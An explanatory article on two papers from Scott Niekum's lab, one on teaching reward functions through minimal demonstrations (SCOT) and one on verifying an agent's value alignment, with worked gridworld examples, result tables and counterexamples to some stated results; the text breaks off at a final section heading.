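# Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Value Alignment Verification: Two Papers from Scott Niekum's Group

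## Why many reward functions explain the same behaviour

Machine teaching for inverse reinforcement learning and value alignment verification are related problems about matching a machine's goals to a person's. In machine teaching, a teacher who knows the goal looks for the smallest set of demonstrations from which a learner will infer it. In value alignment verification, a tester looks for the smallest set of questions whose answers show whether a machine that has finished learning has the right goal.

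Brown and Niekum (2019) posed the teaching problem in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) took up the testing problem in *Value Alignment Verification*. They wanted a short exam that a person could give to any agent, which they compared to a "driver's test". They pointed out that most earlier work on value alignment trains an agent toward a person's goals over many interactions but provides no way to check whether the training has worked.

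Both papers came from the Personal Autonomous Robotics Lab (PeARL), which Scott Niekum directed at the University of Texas at Austin. The lab's aim, according to its page on the UTCS Artificial Intelligence site, *The Personal Autonomous Robotics Lab (PeARL)*, was personal robots that can work in homes and workplaces with little help from robotics experts. Daniel Brown was Niekum's doctoral student from 2016 to 2020, according to Niekum's curriculum vitae. By the second paper, Brown was a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley with co-author Anca Dragan, and Jordan Schneider, who shares first authorship with Brown, was at Austin. Brown has been an assistant professor at the University of Utah since 2022, according to Brown's curriculum vitae, and runs a lab there. Niekum moved to UMass Amherst the same year and directs the Safe, Confident, and Aligned Learning + Robotics Lab (SCALAR) there.

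### States, actions and rewards

Both papers use the Markov decision process, the standard model of decisions made in sequence. At each step the agent is in some state and picks an action, which leads to a next state, perhaps with some randomness. A reward function gives each state a number, which the agent receives when it visits that state. A policy specifies an action for each state, or a mix of actions with probabilities.

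Rewards that come later count for less. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and a reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 1 now, 0.9 one step from now and 0.81 two steps from now. Discounting keeps the total finite even when the agent never stops, so with the same γ, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10.

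The action value, or Q-value, of an action in a state is the expected discounted total reward from taking that action once and then following the agent's policy. In every state, an optimal policy takes an action with the highest Q-value. When two actions tie for the highest Q-value, there is more than one optimal policy.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour it assumes to be optimal, whereas reinforcement learning looks for good behaviour given a reward function. A learner who knows the reward function can work out what to do in states the demonstrator never visited, where a record of actions gives no guidance. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) set out the mathematics and identified the main obstacle, which they called degeneracy: a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal.

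### Comparing two actions with a linear inequality

The size and shape of that set become easy to describe once the reward has a particular form. Suppose that a list of features, φ(s), describes each state s. In a driving problem the features might record the car's speed and its distance from the edge of the lane. The reward is then a weighted sum of the features:

R(s) = w · φ(s) = w₀φ₀(s) + w₁φ₁(s) + …

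The reward weights w fully specify what the agent wants. Brown and Niekum, and later Brown and colleagues, regard this linear form as a mild restriction, because a feature can be any nonlinear function of the state, including the output of a neural network. In a small problem, every state can have its own feature, so the weights can assign any reward to any state. Knowing the features in advance is a more demanding requirement, because with the wrong features no choice of weights will express the goal.

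Now take some action a in state s, follow the policy afterwards, and add up the features of the states along the way, multiplying each by the discount for its step. The expected result is a list of numbers, μ(s, a), the expected discounted feature counts of the action. (The 2021 paper writes Φ for the same thing.) If the second feature marks grey cells on a grid, the second number in μ(s, a) is the discounted number of visits to grey cells. Since the same weights apply at every step, they factor out of the sum:

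Q(s, a) = w · μ(s, a)

The feature counts depend on the environment and the policy, not on the reward weights, so they only need to be computed once for each policy. The policy's expected return under any set of weights is then the sum of each count multiplied by its weight.

Action a is therefore at least as good as action b in state s exactly when

w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

This is a linear inequality in the weights, also called a half-space constraint. The weights that satisfy it lie on one side of a flat boundary through the origin, which is a line when there are two features. An observer who sees a demonstrator choose a over b, and trusts the demonstrator to act optimally, can discard all the weights on the other side.

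### The consistent reward set

There is one such inequality for each combination of a state, an action the policy takes there and an alternative action. The policy is optimal under exactly the weights that satisfy all of these inequalities, and those weights form an intersection of half-spaces.

One direction of that claim is immediate, since an optimal action must have a Q-value at least as high as any alternative. The other direction follows from the policy improvement theorem, a basic result of reinforcement learning. Each inequality considers only a single departure from the policy, with a return to it at the next step, but the theorem implies that if no single departure improves on the policy in any state, no combination of departures does either.

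For a finite number of states, Ng and Russell gave the condition in matrix form, which both later papers restate. For every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

Here R is the column vector of state rewards, P_π is the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, and P_a is the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent always takes action a. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state under the policy. The first bracket compares the expected value of the next state under the policy with its expected value under action a. The reward in the current state cancels because the agent collects it either way.

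Brown and Niekum call the resulting set the behavioral equivalence class of the policy. Brown and colleagues call it the consistent reward set, which is the better description because the rewards in the set are all consistent with the policy but not all equivalent to one another.

The set of reward functions that explain a behaviour is always infinite. Every boundary of the set passes through the origin, so doubling or halving all the weights never moves them across a boundary. This makes the set a cone. Ng and Russell proposed heuristics for picking one member, preferring a reward function that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from worse ones. The two later papers keep the whole set and work with its boundaries.

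### A grid with six cells

Brown and Niekum illustrate the idea with a grid of two rows and three columns, and the 2021 paper uses it again. The top left cell is terminal: the agent collects its reward on arrival and the episode ends. The top middle cell is grey and the other five, including the terminal one, are white. There are two features, "white" and "grey", with weights w₀ and w₁. The agent can move up, down, left or right, a move into the outer wall leaves it where it is, and the discount factor is 0.9. The policy to explain is this one:

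| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | white, terminal | grey: go left | white: go down |
| Bottom | white: go up | white: go left | white: go left |

The interesting choice is in the top right corner. The short way to the terminal cell takes two moves and passes through the grey cell. The policy goes around instead, down, left, left and up, which takes four moves and stays on white. Counting the starting cell, the discounted totals are:

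- Detour: w₀(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561) = 4.0951w₀
- Through the grey cell: w₀ + 0.9w₁ + 0.81w₀ = 1.81w₀ + 0.9w₁

So the feature counts are (4.0951, 0) for going down and (1.81, 0.9) for going left. The detour is at least as good when 2.2851w₀ ≥ 0.9w₁. Dividing by 0.9 gives

(1 + 0.81 + 0.729)w₀ ≥ w₁, or 2.539w₀ − w₁ ≥ 0

A second constraint comes from the walls. From the bottom left cell, the policy goes up and ends the episode, collecting a total of 1.9w₀. An agent that first bumped into the left wall and then went up would collect 2.71w₀. Going straight up is at least as good only if 1.9w₀ ≥ 2.71w₀, which means w₀ ≤ 0. If white cells had a positive reward, the agent would collect more by delaying the end of the episode.

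There are fifteen comparisons in all, three alternatives in each of the five cells where the agent has a choice. Twelve of them reduce to w₀ ≤ 0. The detour gives 2.539w₀ ≥ w₁. The remaining two are w₀ ≥ w₁, from the bottom middle cell, where the agent could cut up through the grey one, and 0.1w₀ ≥ w₁, from the grey cell itself, where it could bump into the wall before leaving. Both are redundant. When w₀ is zero or negative, 2.539w₀ is no larger than w₀ or 0.1w₀, so any grey weight that passes the detour test passes the other two as well. Two binding constraints are left:

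2.539w₀ − w₁ ≥ 0 and w₀ ≤ 0

Together they also force w₁ to be zero or negative. With w₀ plotted horizontally and w₁ vertically, the consistent reward set is a wedge about 21.5 degrees wide that points down and slightly left. The policy rules out about 94 per cent of the possible directions for the weights, but infinitely many weights remain inside the wedge.

A few choices of weights show how the boundary works for an agent that starts in the top right corner:

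| Weights (white, grey) | Value of the detour | Value of the grey route | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −4) | −4.10 | −5.41 | takes the detour |
| (−2, −6) | −8.19 | −9.02 | takes the detour |
| (−1, −2.539) | −4.10 | −4.10 | either |
| (−1, −2) | −4.10 | −3.61 | goes through grey |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | anything |

The first two rows matter most. An agent with weights (−2, −6) dislikes grey three times as much as white, and an agent with weights (−1, −4) dislikes it four times as much, so neither set of weights is a rescaling of the other. Yet both sets lie inside the wedge, and the two agents act identically in all six cells. An observer could not tell them apart by watching them on this grid, so exact recovery of the reward function is impossible here even from a complete and error-free record of the policy.

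Recovering the teacher's exact reward function is also unnecessary here. Brown and Niekum judge a learner by how much return its policy loses under the teacher's reward function. If the teacher's weights are (−1, −4) and the learner infers (−2, −6), the loss is zero. Their teaching algorithm, SCOT (Set Cover Optimal Teaching), can therefore focus on teaching the boundaries of the wedge and let the learner choose any weights inside it. Brown and colleagues similarly point out that a robot may still be perfectly aligned if its reward function differs from the human's in some state, so a test that required equal rewards would fail robots that behave correctly.

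On the boundary of the wedge, the policy in the grid is only one of several optimal policies, and some of the others are bad by the teacher's standards. The all-zero reward function satisfies every inequality, for this policy and any other, because it makes every policy optimal. Weights of (0, −1) put no penalty on white cells, so an agent with those weights could wander around the bottom row forever. On the other edge, at (−1, −2.539), the agent has no reason to prefer the detour. This matters more to a tester than to someone who only wants to explain behaviour, and Brown and colleagues respond by making the inequalities strict, which gives a region they call the aligned reward polytope.

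The wedge also depends on the grid and the discount factor. If we add a third row of white cells and wall off the cell beneath the grey one, the detour from the top right corner takes six moves. It is now worthwhile only if the penalty for grey is at least 3.79 times the penalty for white. The agent with weights (−1, −4) still goes around, for a discounted return of −5.22 rather than the −5.41 it would get by cutting through the grey cell. The agent with weights (−2, −6) now cuts through, because that returns −9.02 and the detour returns −10.43.

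## The smallest set of demonstrations that teaches a reward

A learning algorithm takes examples and produces a model. In machine teaching, the teacher starts with the model and works out which examples would produce it. The teacher has to know how the learner learns, because the same examples can lead two learners to different models.

Brown and Niekum write the problem for a teacher with reward weights w_T, who chooses a set of demonstrations D:

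minimise |D|, subject to w_T · (μ_T − μ_L) ≤ ε

|D| is the number of demonstrations, which are either single state-action pairs or whole trajectories. The learner infers reward weights from D and adopts the optimal policy for those weights. μ_T and μ_L are the expected discounted feature counts of the teacher's and learner's policies, so the left side of the constraint is how much lower the learner's return is than the teacher's under the teacher's reward. Setting ε to zero requires the learner's policy to match the teacher's return.

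Direct search is impractical because 81 possible demonstrations form about 2.4 × 10²⁴ sets, and the teacher would have to run the learner's algorithm on each. Brown and Niekum instead look for a few demonstrations that rule out all the weights that the full policy rules out. The learner then has zero loss whichever of the remaining weights it learns, except for some weights on the boundary of the consistent reward set, which matter more for testing.

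### Where to start a demonstration

The six-cell grid shows how much the choice of demonstration matters. The table lists what remains after a single demonstration from each cell, with w₀ for white and w₁ for grey:

| Starting cell | Path | Constraints | Width of the remaining wedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | up | w₀ ≤ 0 | 180° |
| Top middle (grey) | left | w₀ ≤ 0, w₁ ≤ 0.1w₀ | 84.3° |
| Bottom middle | left, up | w₀ ≤ 0, w₁ ≤ w₀ | 45° |
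| Bottom right | left, left, up | w₀ ≤ 0, w₁ ≤ w₀ | 45° |
| Top right | down, left, left, up | w₀ ≤ 0, w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀ | 21.5° |

The last row is the whole consistent reward set, so one demonstration from the top right corner conveys as much as the complete policy. A learner who saw only the demonstration from the bottom right could settle on weights of (−1, −2). Starting from the top right corner, that learner would cut through the grey cell, a loss of 1.31 for a teacher with weights of (−1, −4). The top right corner is the most informative start because the two routes from there are close in value, so taking the longer one shows how much the teacher dislikes grey.

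### The earlier method and why it stops too soon

Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, had already used these half-spaces to choose demonstrations. Their algorithm samples random weight vectors from a cube and estimates the volume of the learner's uncertainty from the fraction that satisfy all the constraints so far. At each step it adds the demonstration that shrinks this volume most, and it stops when the volume falls below a threshold.

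On four small navigation tasks, a learner given randomly chosen demonstrations needed 8 to 16 times as many to do about as well. Cakmak and Lopes also asked 80 people to choose demonstrations for a simulated robot. Five of the 40 who had no guidance found an optimal set, compared with 17 of the 40 who were advised to show choices between viable alternatives.

A small volume does not guarantee a small policy loss, so the right threshold differs from one problem to the next. Ties make this worse. Suppose two actions are equally good in some state and the teacher demonstrates both. The first demonstration implies w · d ≥ 0, where d is the difference between their feature counts, and the second implies w · d ≤ 0, so w · d = 0. With three features, this confines the weights to a plane, which has no volume. The algorithm then reports zero uncertainty and stops, although all the directions within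 the plane may still be possible. Because it always picks the demonstration that removes the most volume, it will show the second action right after the first.

Sampling can also miss small regions. A region that fills less than a ten-millionth of the cube will probably contain none of ten million random points, and regions that small are common when there are many features.

### SCOT step by step

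SCOT works with the boundaries of the consistent reward set and never measures its volume.

1. Solve for the optimal policy under the teacher's weights. This is the only full reinforcement learning problem in the procedure.
2. Compute the feature counts μ(s, a) for each state and action. They obey a recursion: the features of the current state, plus γ times the expected feature counts from the next state onward.
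3. List the half-space constraints. Scale each constraint's vector to length one, and drop duplicates and constraints that are all zeros.
4. Remove redundant constraints by linear programming. To test n · w ≥ 0, take it off the list and minimise n · w subject to the rest. If the minimum is still zero, the other constraints already imply this one and it can go. If n · w can go negative, the constraint stays.
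5. Generate candidate demonstrations by following the optimal policy from every possible starting state, and work out which constraints each one reveals. One trajectory per state is enough if the policy is deterministic.
6. Pick the candidate that reveals the most constraints not yet covered, and repeat until none are left.

On the six-cell grid, step 4 reduces fifteen comparisons to two constraints. The trajectory from the top right corner covers both constraints, while the others cover only w₀ ≤ 0, so SCOT picks that trajectory and stops.

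Step 6 is a greedy solution to the set cover problem, where the goal is to cover a collection of elements with as few of the available sets as possible. Here, the elements are constraints and the sets are demonstrations.

### The test on random grids

Brown and Niekum compared the methods on 20 random 9 × 9 grids. Each cell had one of eight features, the discount factor was 0.95 and each demonstration was a single state-action pair. A Bayesian IRL learner then inferred a reward function from the chosen pairs. These are the averages:

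| Method | Pairs | Policy loss | Wrong actions | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 10⁵ samples | 5.2 | 1.539 | 31.4% | 568 |
| Volume, 10⁶ samples | 6.7 | 1.076 | 19.6% | 1,621 |
| Volume, 10⁷ samples | 8.5 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.001 | 0.67% | 0.97 |
| SCOT without step 4 | 66.7 | 0.001 | 0.62% | 12.4 |
| Random choice | 17.7 | 0.015 | 10.1% | 0 |

The volume method stopped with about half as many pairs as SCOT, and the learner then chose the wrong action in nearly a fifth of the states. The volume method's best run took almost three hours, compared with one second for SCOT. Without the step that removes redundant constraints, SCOT used nearly four times as many pairs for no real gain in accuracy.

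Random choice is the more informative comparison because it used about as many pairs as SCOT. It led to fifteen times as many wrong actions as SCOT did, but its policy loss was only 0.015, far below that of any volume run, so most of those actions must have lost little reward. Much of the volume method's poor performance therefore comes from stopping early, and the table does not show how good its choices would have been with 17 pairs.

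In a separate test on 6 × 6 grids, Brown and Niekum used a deterministic policy, which avoids the problem with ties. The volume method still chose too few demonstrations when there were ten or more features.

### What the greedy step guarantees

Brown and Niekum state that SCOT is a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the minimum number of demonstrations, but that factor, about 0.63, applies to a different problem. Feige gives both results in *Approximation Thresholds for Combinatorial Optimization Problems*. If the number of sets is fixed and the goal is to cover as many elements as possible, the greedy method covers at least 63 per cent as many as the best choice would. If the goal is to cover all n elements with as few sets as possible, as in SCOT, the greedy method may use about ln n times the minimum. Cakmak and Lopes used the (1 − 1/e) factor for the first kind of problem, to bound how much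 uncertainty their greedy choices remove.

For example, suppose there are 30 constraints in two rows of 15, and two trajectories that cover one row each. The smallest set that covers every constraint then has two trajectories. Now add four trajectories that cover 16, 8, 4 and 2 constraints, half from each row and without overlap. The greedy method first takes the trajectory that covers 16, because a row has only 15. That leaves seven constraints in each row, so it next takes the one that covers 8, and then the last two for the same reason. It uses four trajectories, twice the minimum, whereas a factor of 1 − 1/e would allow at most 1.58 times the minimum. Larger versions of the example can make the ratio arbitrarily large.

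Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can do much better in the worst case, because none can guarantee a factor of c ln n for set cover with c below 1, according to *A Chronology of Set Cover Inapproximability Results* (2021). In *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent*, Bharti, Wright and colleagues (2023) also use linear programs followed by set cover, but for a related problem in which the learner copies actions with a linear rule and infers no reward. They proved that finding the smallest teaching set is NP-hard. Their greedy version guarantees a factor of log(|A| − 1), where |A| is the number of actions.

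The correct bound for SCOT can still be useful. *Understanding Set Cover* (2012) credits Chvátal with a version that depends only on b, the size of the largest set. In this version, the greedy method uses at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/b times the minimum number of sets. In a grid with four moves, one state-action pair reveals at most three constraints, so the factor is at most 1.83. SCOT used 17.2 pairs on average, so the smallest possible covers of the same constraints averaged at least 9.4 pairs. The bound is weaker for long trajectories because each one can reveal many more constraints.

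### What the learner has to do

The guarantee that the learner ends up with a good policy also assumes that the teacher knows the environment's dynamics, the features and its own reward weights, and that the learner knows the dynamics and features. The demonstrations must be free of errors, and the learner must treat them as error-free. Bayesian IRL assumes that a demonstrator picks action a with probability proportional to exp(αQ(s, a)), where α expresses confidence in the demonstrator. The learner discards all weights on the wrong side of a half-space only as α goes to infinity.

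This assumption matters particularly for SCOT because the most informative demonstrations are often choices between actions of nearly equal value. For example, when α = 1, moving down from the top right corner of the six-cell grid has a probability of 0.42 under weights of (−1, −4) and 0.23 under (−1, −2), so seeing that move once shifts the odds by less than a factor of two. When α = 100, the value that Brown and Niekum used, seeing it once all but rules out (−1, −2).

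The argument also has a gap when demonstrations are single actions. SCOT computes its half-spaces from the teacher's policy in every state, but the learner has seen only part of that policy. To evaluate candidate weights, the learner assumes optimal behaviour under those weights after the demonstrated action. By SCOT's calculation, the single move down from the top right corner reveals both constraints. Yet a learner considering weights of (1, 0) would judge that move optimal, since an agent that likes white cells can go down and keep moving among them forever. Two other moves are equally good under those weights, so the likelihood of the weights falls to a third, not to zero.

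Complete trajectories close this gap. If every action up to the end of the episode is optimal under the candidate weights, the learner and SCOT assign the path the same value, and the learner's constraints are at least as strict as SCOT's. The 9 × 9 test used single pairs, but the learner's low error rate suggests that the gap had little effect there.

### A benchmark and a learner that expects to be taught

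In active IRL, the learner chooses which states to ask about. Brown and Niekum used SCOT to judge how good these choices are. On 100 random 10 × 10 grids with ten features, they compared SCOT's sequence of demonstrations with random queries and three published strategies. Each query returned an optimal trajectory of 20 steps.

All the active strategies performed similarly at first. Asking about the state where the learner was least sure of the action eventually did no better than asking at random. Asking where the learner's policy might lose most, as measured by the 95th percentile of its possible loss, performed almost as well as SCOT.

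Brown and Niekum describe this benchmark as a lower bound on the number of queries, but it is only approximate. A greedy solution can be larger than the minimum, so an active learner could need fewer queries than the benchmark. The comparison still shows how close a learner can get to a teacher who already knows the reward.

Their other application changes the learner. Standard IRL treats demonstrations as random samples of the teacher's behaviour, but people who are teaching do not behave as they do when simply performing a task, as Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, found in two experiments. Bayesian Information-Optimal IRL (BIO-IRL) therefore looks for a reward function that makes the demonstrations both optimal and informative. It multiplies the usual likelihood by an extra term:

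P(D | R) ∝ exp(−λ · infoGap(D, R)) × ∏ P(a | s, R)

For each candidate reward function R, the learner runs SCOT to find the demonstrations a good teacher of R would have given. The information gap is the difference in how well those demonstrations and the actual ones match the boundaries of R's consistent reward set. This comparison lets the learner draw conclusions from what the teacher left out. A larger λ means more trust in the teacher, and λ = 0 gives ordinary Bayesian IRL. In a short chain of orange, white and black states, one demonstration fits several policies equally well under ordinary Bayesian IRL. BIO-IRL favours the policy that treats orange and black as equally good, because a teacher who preferred one would have chosen a more revealing path.

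Brown and Niekum tested BIO-IRL on a simulated task in which balls on a table must go into one of four corner bins. Across 50 random reward functions, it learned from fewer demonstrations than ordinary Bayesian IRL. But SCOT chose the demonstrations, so the teacher behaved exactly as BIO-IRL assumes. Human teachers are less reliable, as the 5 successes out of 40 in the earlier study suggest. A learner that treats a careless omission as informative could do worse than one that ignores it.

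### Teaching people what a robot will do

The teacher can also be a robot and the learner a person. In *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, a doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon, Lee (2024) credits the SCOT paper as inspiration. In one study, 54 people watched two or three demonstrations in each of three grid games and then predicted the robot's path in new layouts. Those who saw SCOT's demonstrations gave optimal answers 61 per cent of the time, compared with 65 and 67 per cent for those who saw less informative sets. The differences were not statistically significant, but people rated SCOT's demonstrations as the least informative.

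Lee suggests that people could not absorb so much from so few examples. The same geometry did predict which questions people would find hard. People answered correctly 89 per cent of the time when many reward weights led to the right answer, and 36 per cent of the time when few did. Lee later added tests and feedback between demonstrations, which reduced the regret of people's answers by 43 per cent compared with a fixed sequence of demonstrations.

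In a follow-up, *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) still saw an apparent ceiling on how well people grasp subtle policies. Participants remembered a policy better after they had seen incorrect demonstrations and explained their reasoning aloud.

### Choosing environments as well as demonstrations

SCOT teaches within one environment, but the set of consistent rewards depends on the environment's layout. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave an ambiguity that only another environment resolves. Their algorithm, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), comes from Brown's group at Utah. It greedily picks environments until together they can reveal every constraint on its list, then greedily picks pieces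 of feedback within them.

Besides demonstrations, HSCOT uses comparisons between two trajectories, corrections to a robot's trajectory, and emergency stops, which it treats as a preference for staying put over carrying on. With an error-free teacher, all four kinds of feedback reduce to half-space constraints on the reward weights. A demonstration gives many constraints and is the most informative kind of feedback when queries are scarce. A comparison gives only one, but it can involve any two trajectories, including two bad ones, so comparisons narrow down the possible weights the most when queries are unlimited.

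Larian and colleagues tested HSCOT on two kinds of grid world, with 50 environments of each kind, 10 of which they held out from teaching. They ran each experiment ten times and compared HSCOT with the same amount of randomly chosen feedback. HSCOT's learners had zero regret in the held-out environments of the first kind and close to zero in those of the second, which contained lava. Random feedback left more regret in both. Maps of the individual lava environments show a mean regret of 0.188 for emergency stops and zero for the other three kinds of feedback.

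With demonstrations, HSCOT used an average of 4.3 environments in the first domain and 5.5 in the second, compared with 5.2 and 7.1 for random feedback. Random feedback covered only a small fraction of the constraints despite using more environments, so a shortage of environments cannot explain its poor results. Larian and colleagues did not compare HSCOT with SCOT confined to a single environment, which would have shown more directly how much the choice of environments adds. HSCOT removes only duplicate constraints from its list, not redundant ones, so it may use more feedback than it needs.

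## Exact value alignment and the tests that certify it

Brown and colleagues had to define what a robot must do to pass the test before they could work out how many questions a tester needs to ask.

### What counts as aligned

Let V*(s) be the highest expected discounted return that any policy can get from state s under the human's reward function. Let V^π(s) be the return that the robot's policy π gets from s, also under the human's reward function. The robot is ε-value aligned in an environment if

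V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε for every state s

Exact value alignment is the case where ε = 0. The robot's own reward function does not appear in the definition.

This requirement applies in every state, so it is stricter than the loss in the teaching problem, which is an average over starting states. Suppose a human on the six-cell grid has weights of (−1, −4) for white and grey, and a robot has weights of (−1, −2). The robot differs from the human only in the top right corner, where it cuts through the grey cell and loses 1.31. Averaged over the five cells where it can start, the loss is 0.26. With a tolerance of 0.5, the robot would be acceptable on average, but it is not aligned because its loss in the corner exceeds the tolerance.

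Later work has relaxed other parts of the definition. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) points out that the definition depends on optimal policies, and proposes a real-valued score for how well a reward function is aligned. The definition also assumes that the human has one true reward function. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) drops that assumption and examines whether a single model will satisfy unseen requirements drawn from a varied population.

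### The test design problem

A test T is a set of questions with a rule for marking the answers. Brown and colleagues look for the smallest test that meets two conditions for every possible robot:

- If the robot is misaligned, it passes with probability at most δ_fpr (a false positive).
- If the robot is aligned, it fails with probability at most δ_fnr (a false negative).

Both conditions are necessary because a tester could avoid false positives by failing every robot, or false negatives by passing every robot. Since the conditions apply to every robot, the tester can write the test once, from the human's reward function and the environment, and give it to any robot.

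Learning the robot's reward function would also show whether the robot is aligned, but it can take more information than the tester needs. On the six-cell grid, the tester only needs to know whether the robot's reward function penalizes grey more than 2.539 times as much as white, not whether the ratio is three or four. The tester could instead run the robot, add up the rewards it earns under the human's reward function, and compare the total with the best possible one. But good results from a few starting states reveal little about states the robot did not visit, and in the real world a misaligned robot can do damage during the measurement.

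### Why the consistent reward set is too large

For exact alignment, Brown and colleagues assume a rational robot, one that always takes an action that is optimal under its own reward function. An obvious test is to check whether the robot's reward weights lie in the consistent reward set of the human's policy, which is the set of weights that make that policy optimal. On the six-cell grid, where w₀ is the weight on white cells and w₁ the weight on grey cells, this set consists of the weights with 2.539w₀ − w₁ ≥ 0 and w₀ ≤ 0.

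Weights of (0, −1) satisfy both constraints, yet a robot with those weights can be badly misaligned. White cells carry no penalty for the robot, so wandering among them forever is as good for it as following the human's policy. Under the human's weights of (−1, −4), wandering from the top right corner returns −10, whereas the human's policy returns −4.10. If the robot's weights are in the consistent reward set, the human's policy is guaranteed to be optimal for the robot, but the robot may follow a different optimal policy.

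The same weights refute the first proposition in the 2019 paper. Brown and Niekum claim that any weights in the set give zero policy loss, unless they give every state the same reward. Weights of (0, −1) give white and grey different rewards, so the exception does not cover them. Brown and Niekum assume that an agent chooses evenly among tied actions, so it eventually reaches the terminal cell, but its return from the top right corner is still about −8.78.

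The error rarely affects a learner that samples its weights at random, because the weights will almost never lie exactly on an edge of the wedge. It is more likely to affect a learner that favours sparse weights, which tends to set some weights to exactly zero.

### The aligned reward polytope

Brown and colleagues exclude these cases by making the inequalities strict. For every state s, every action a that is optimal for the human and every action b that is not, the robot's weights w′ must satisfy

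w′ · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) > 0

The feature counts μ(s, a) are those of an agent that takes action a in state s and then follows the human's optimal policy. The weights that satisfy all these inequalities form the aligned reward polytope (ARP). Two actions that are both optimal for the human produce no inequality, because the human does not mind which one the robot takes.

On the six-cell grid, the ARP is the inside of the wedge without its edges. These are the results for four robots:

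| Robot's weights (white, grey) | 2.539w₀ − w₁ | −w₀ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, −6) | 0.92 | 2 | pass |
| (−1, −2) | −0.54 | 1 | fail |
| (0, −1) | 1 | 0 | fail |
| (−1, −2.539) | 0 | 1 | fail |

The test correctly fails the robot in the last row, because that robot might go through the grey cell instead of taking the detour.

### How many questions the test needs

Theorem 1 of the 2021 paper covers a rational robot that uses the same features as the human. It says that a tester can verify exact alignment efficiently with any of four kinds of question:

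- **Reward weights.** If the robot can report w′, one query is enough.
- **Rewards of states.** Each answer gives one linear equation, w′ · φ(s) = R′(s). With k features, at most k well-chosen states determine the weights. On the grid, the tester asks about one white cell and the grey one.
- **Values.** The tester can work out the reward of a state from the robot's Q-value for one action there and the values of the states that might follow. If an action can lead to at most d different states, this takes up to d + 1 queries per state and k(d + 1) in total.
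- **Preferences between trajectories.** Each answer puts the robot's weights on one side of a boundary, and Brown and colleagues state that a logarithmic number of preferences is enough to approximate the region.

For example, value queries to the robot with weights of (−1, −2) return a Q-value of −1.9 for going up from the bottom left, a Q-value of −2.9 for going left from the grey cell, and a value of −1 for the terminal cell that both moves lead to. Subtracting 0.9 × (−1) from each Q-value gives rewards of −1 for white and −2 for grey. The bound allows four queries here, but three are enough because both moves end in the same cell.

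Under the first three kinds of access, the tester ends up with the robot's complete weights. The number of questions depends on the features and the environment, not on the human's values, and the ARP is used only to check the answers. These counts therefore show no saving over learning the robot's reward function, although that saving was the reason for asking only for a verdict.

Asking the robot for its preferences is a more direct test. On the grid, two questions are enough to verify alignment. One is whether, starting from the top right corner, the robot prefers the detour or the path through grey. The other is whether, starting from the bottom left, it prefers to go straight up or to bump into the wall first. The differences in feature counts between the paths in each pair give exactly the two binding constraints.

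The logarithmic count applies to random preferences, and the argument for it is weak. It comes from an earlier paper by the same lab, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), which assumes a finite number of candidate weights and a supply of random comparisons. If each comparison eliminates half of the remaining wrong candidates, k comparisons leave 1/2^k of them, and seven are enough to remove 99 per cent.

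The halving also assumes that all wrong candidates are equally easy to eliminate, but those close to the robot's true weights are much harder, because few boundaries separate them from those weights. With two features and boundaries at uniformly random angles, the directions that survive k comparisons make up 1/(k + 1) of the circle on average, so removing 99 per cent takes 99 comparisons. A tester could restore the halving by choosing each comparison to bisect the remaining directions, but the questions would then depend on the robot's earlier answers, and the test would no longer be the same for every robot.

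### When the human is indifferent

Theorem 1 relies on the lemma that every robot with weights in the ARP is exactly aligned. A small counterexample, which is in neither paper, shows that the lemma can fail when the human has tied optimal actions.

In state s, action a leads to state t, where the episode ends. Action b leads to state s₂, from which the agent can end the episode in either x or y. The discount factor is 0.9.

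| State | Human's reward | Robot's reward |
|---|---|---|
| s, s₂ and x | 0 | 0 |
| t | 1 | 1 |
| y | 0 | 2 |

The human prefers a, worth 0.9, to b, worth 0. The human is indifferent at s₂, so suppose the human's policy chooses x and y with equal probability. The only inequality in the test compares a with b in state s, using the robot's rewards and the human's policy. Action a scores 0.9, and action b scores 0.81 × (½ × 0 + ½ × 2) = 0.81. The robot passes because a scores higher.

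But the robot will take b and then y instead of choosing evenly at s₂. This is worth 0.81 × 2 = 1.62 to the robot, and the human gets 0 instead of 0.9.

The proof goes wrong when it replaces Q-values under the human's policy with the robot's own optimal Q-values. The two agree only if the human's policy is also optimal for the robot. The strict inequalities guarantee this when every state has a single optimal action for the human, because they then imply that any single departure from the human's policy makes the robot worse off. By the policy improvement theorem, the human's policy is then the robot's only optimal policy, and the lemma holds. When several actions are equally good for the human, no inequality constrains how the robot chooses between them. Each cell of the six-cell grid has a single best action under weights of (−1, −4), so the results above still hold.

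Ties can also make an aligned robot fail the test. Suppose action a leads to a choice between x and y, which are both worth 1 to the human, and action b ends the episode with nothing. A robot that values x at 1 and y at −3 would take a and then x, as the human would want. But the test averages the robot's values for x and y, so it scores a at −0.81 and b at 0, and the robot fails.

This situation is fairly common. In an open grid, going up and then right often costs the same as going right and then up, so many cells have two optimal actions. A tester who has the robot's weights can avoid the problem by finding the robot's optimal actions and evaluating the worst combination of them under the human's reward function. This requires solving a new planning problem for each robot, which the ARP was meant to make unnecessary.

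### Two environments that cover all the others

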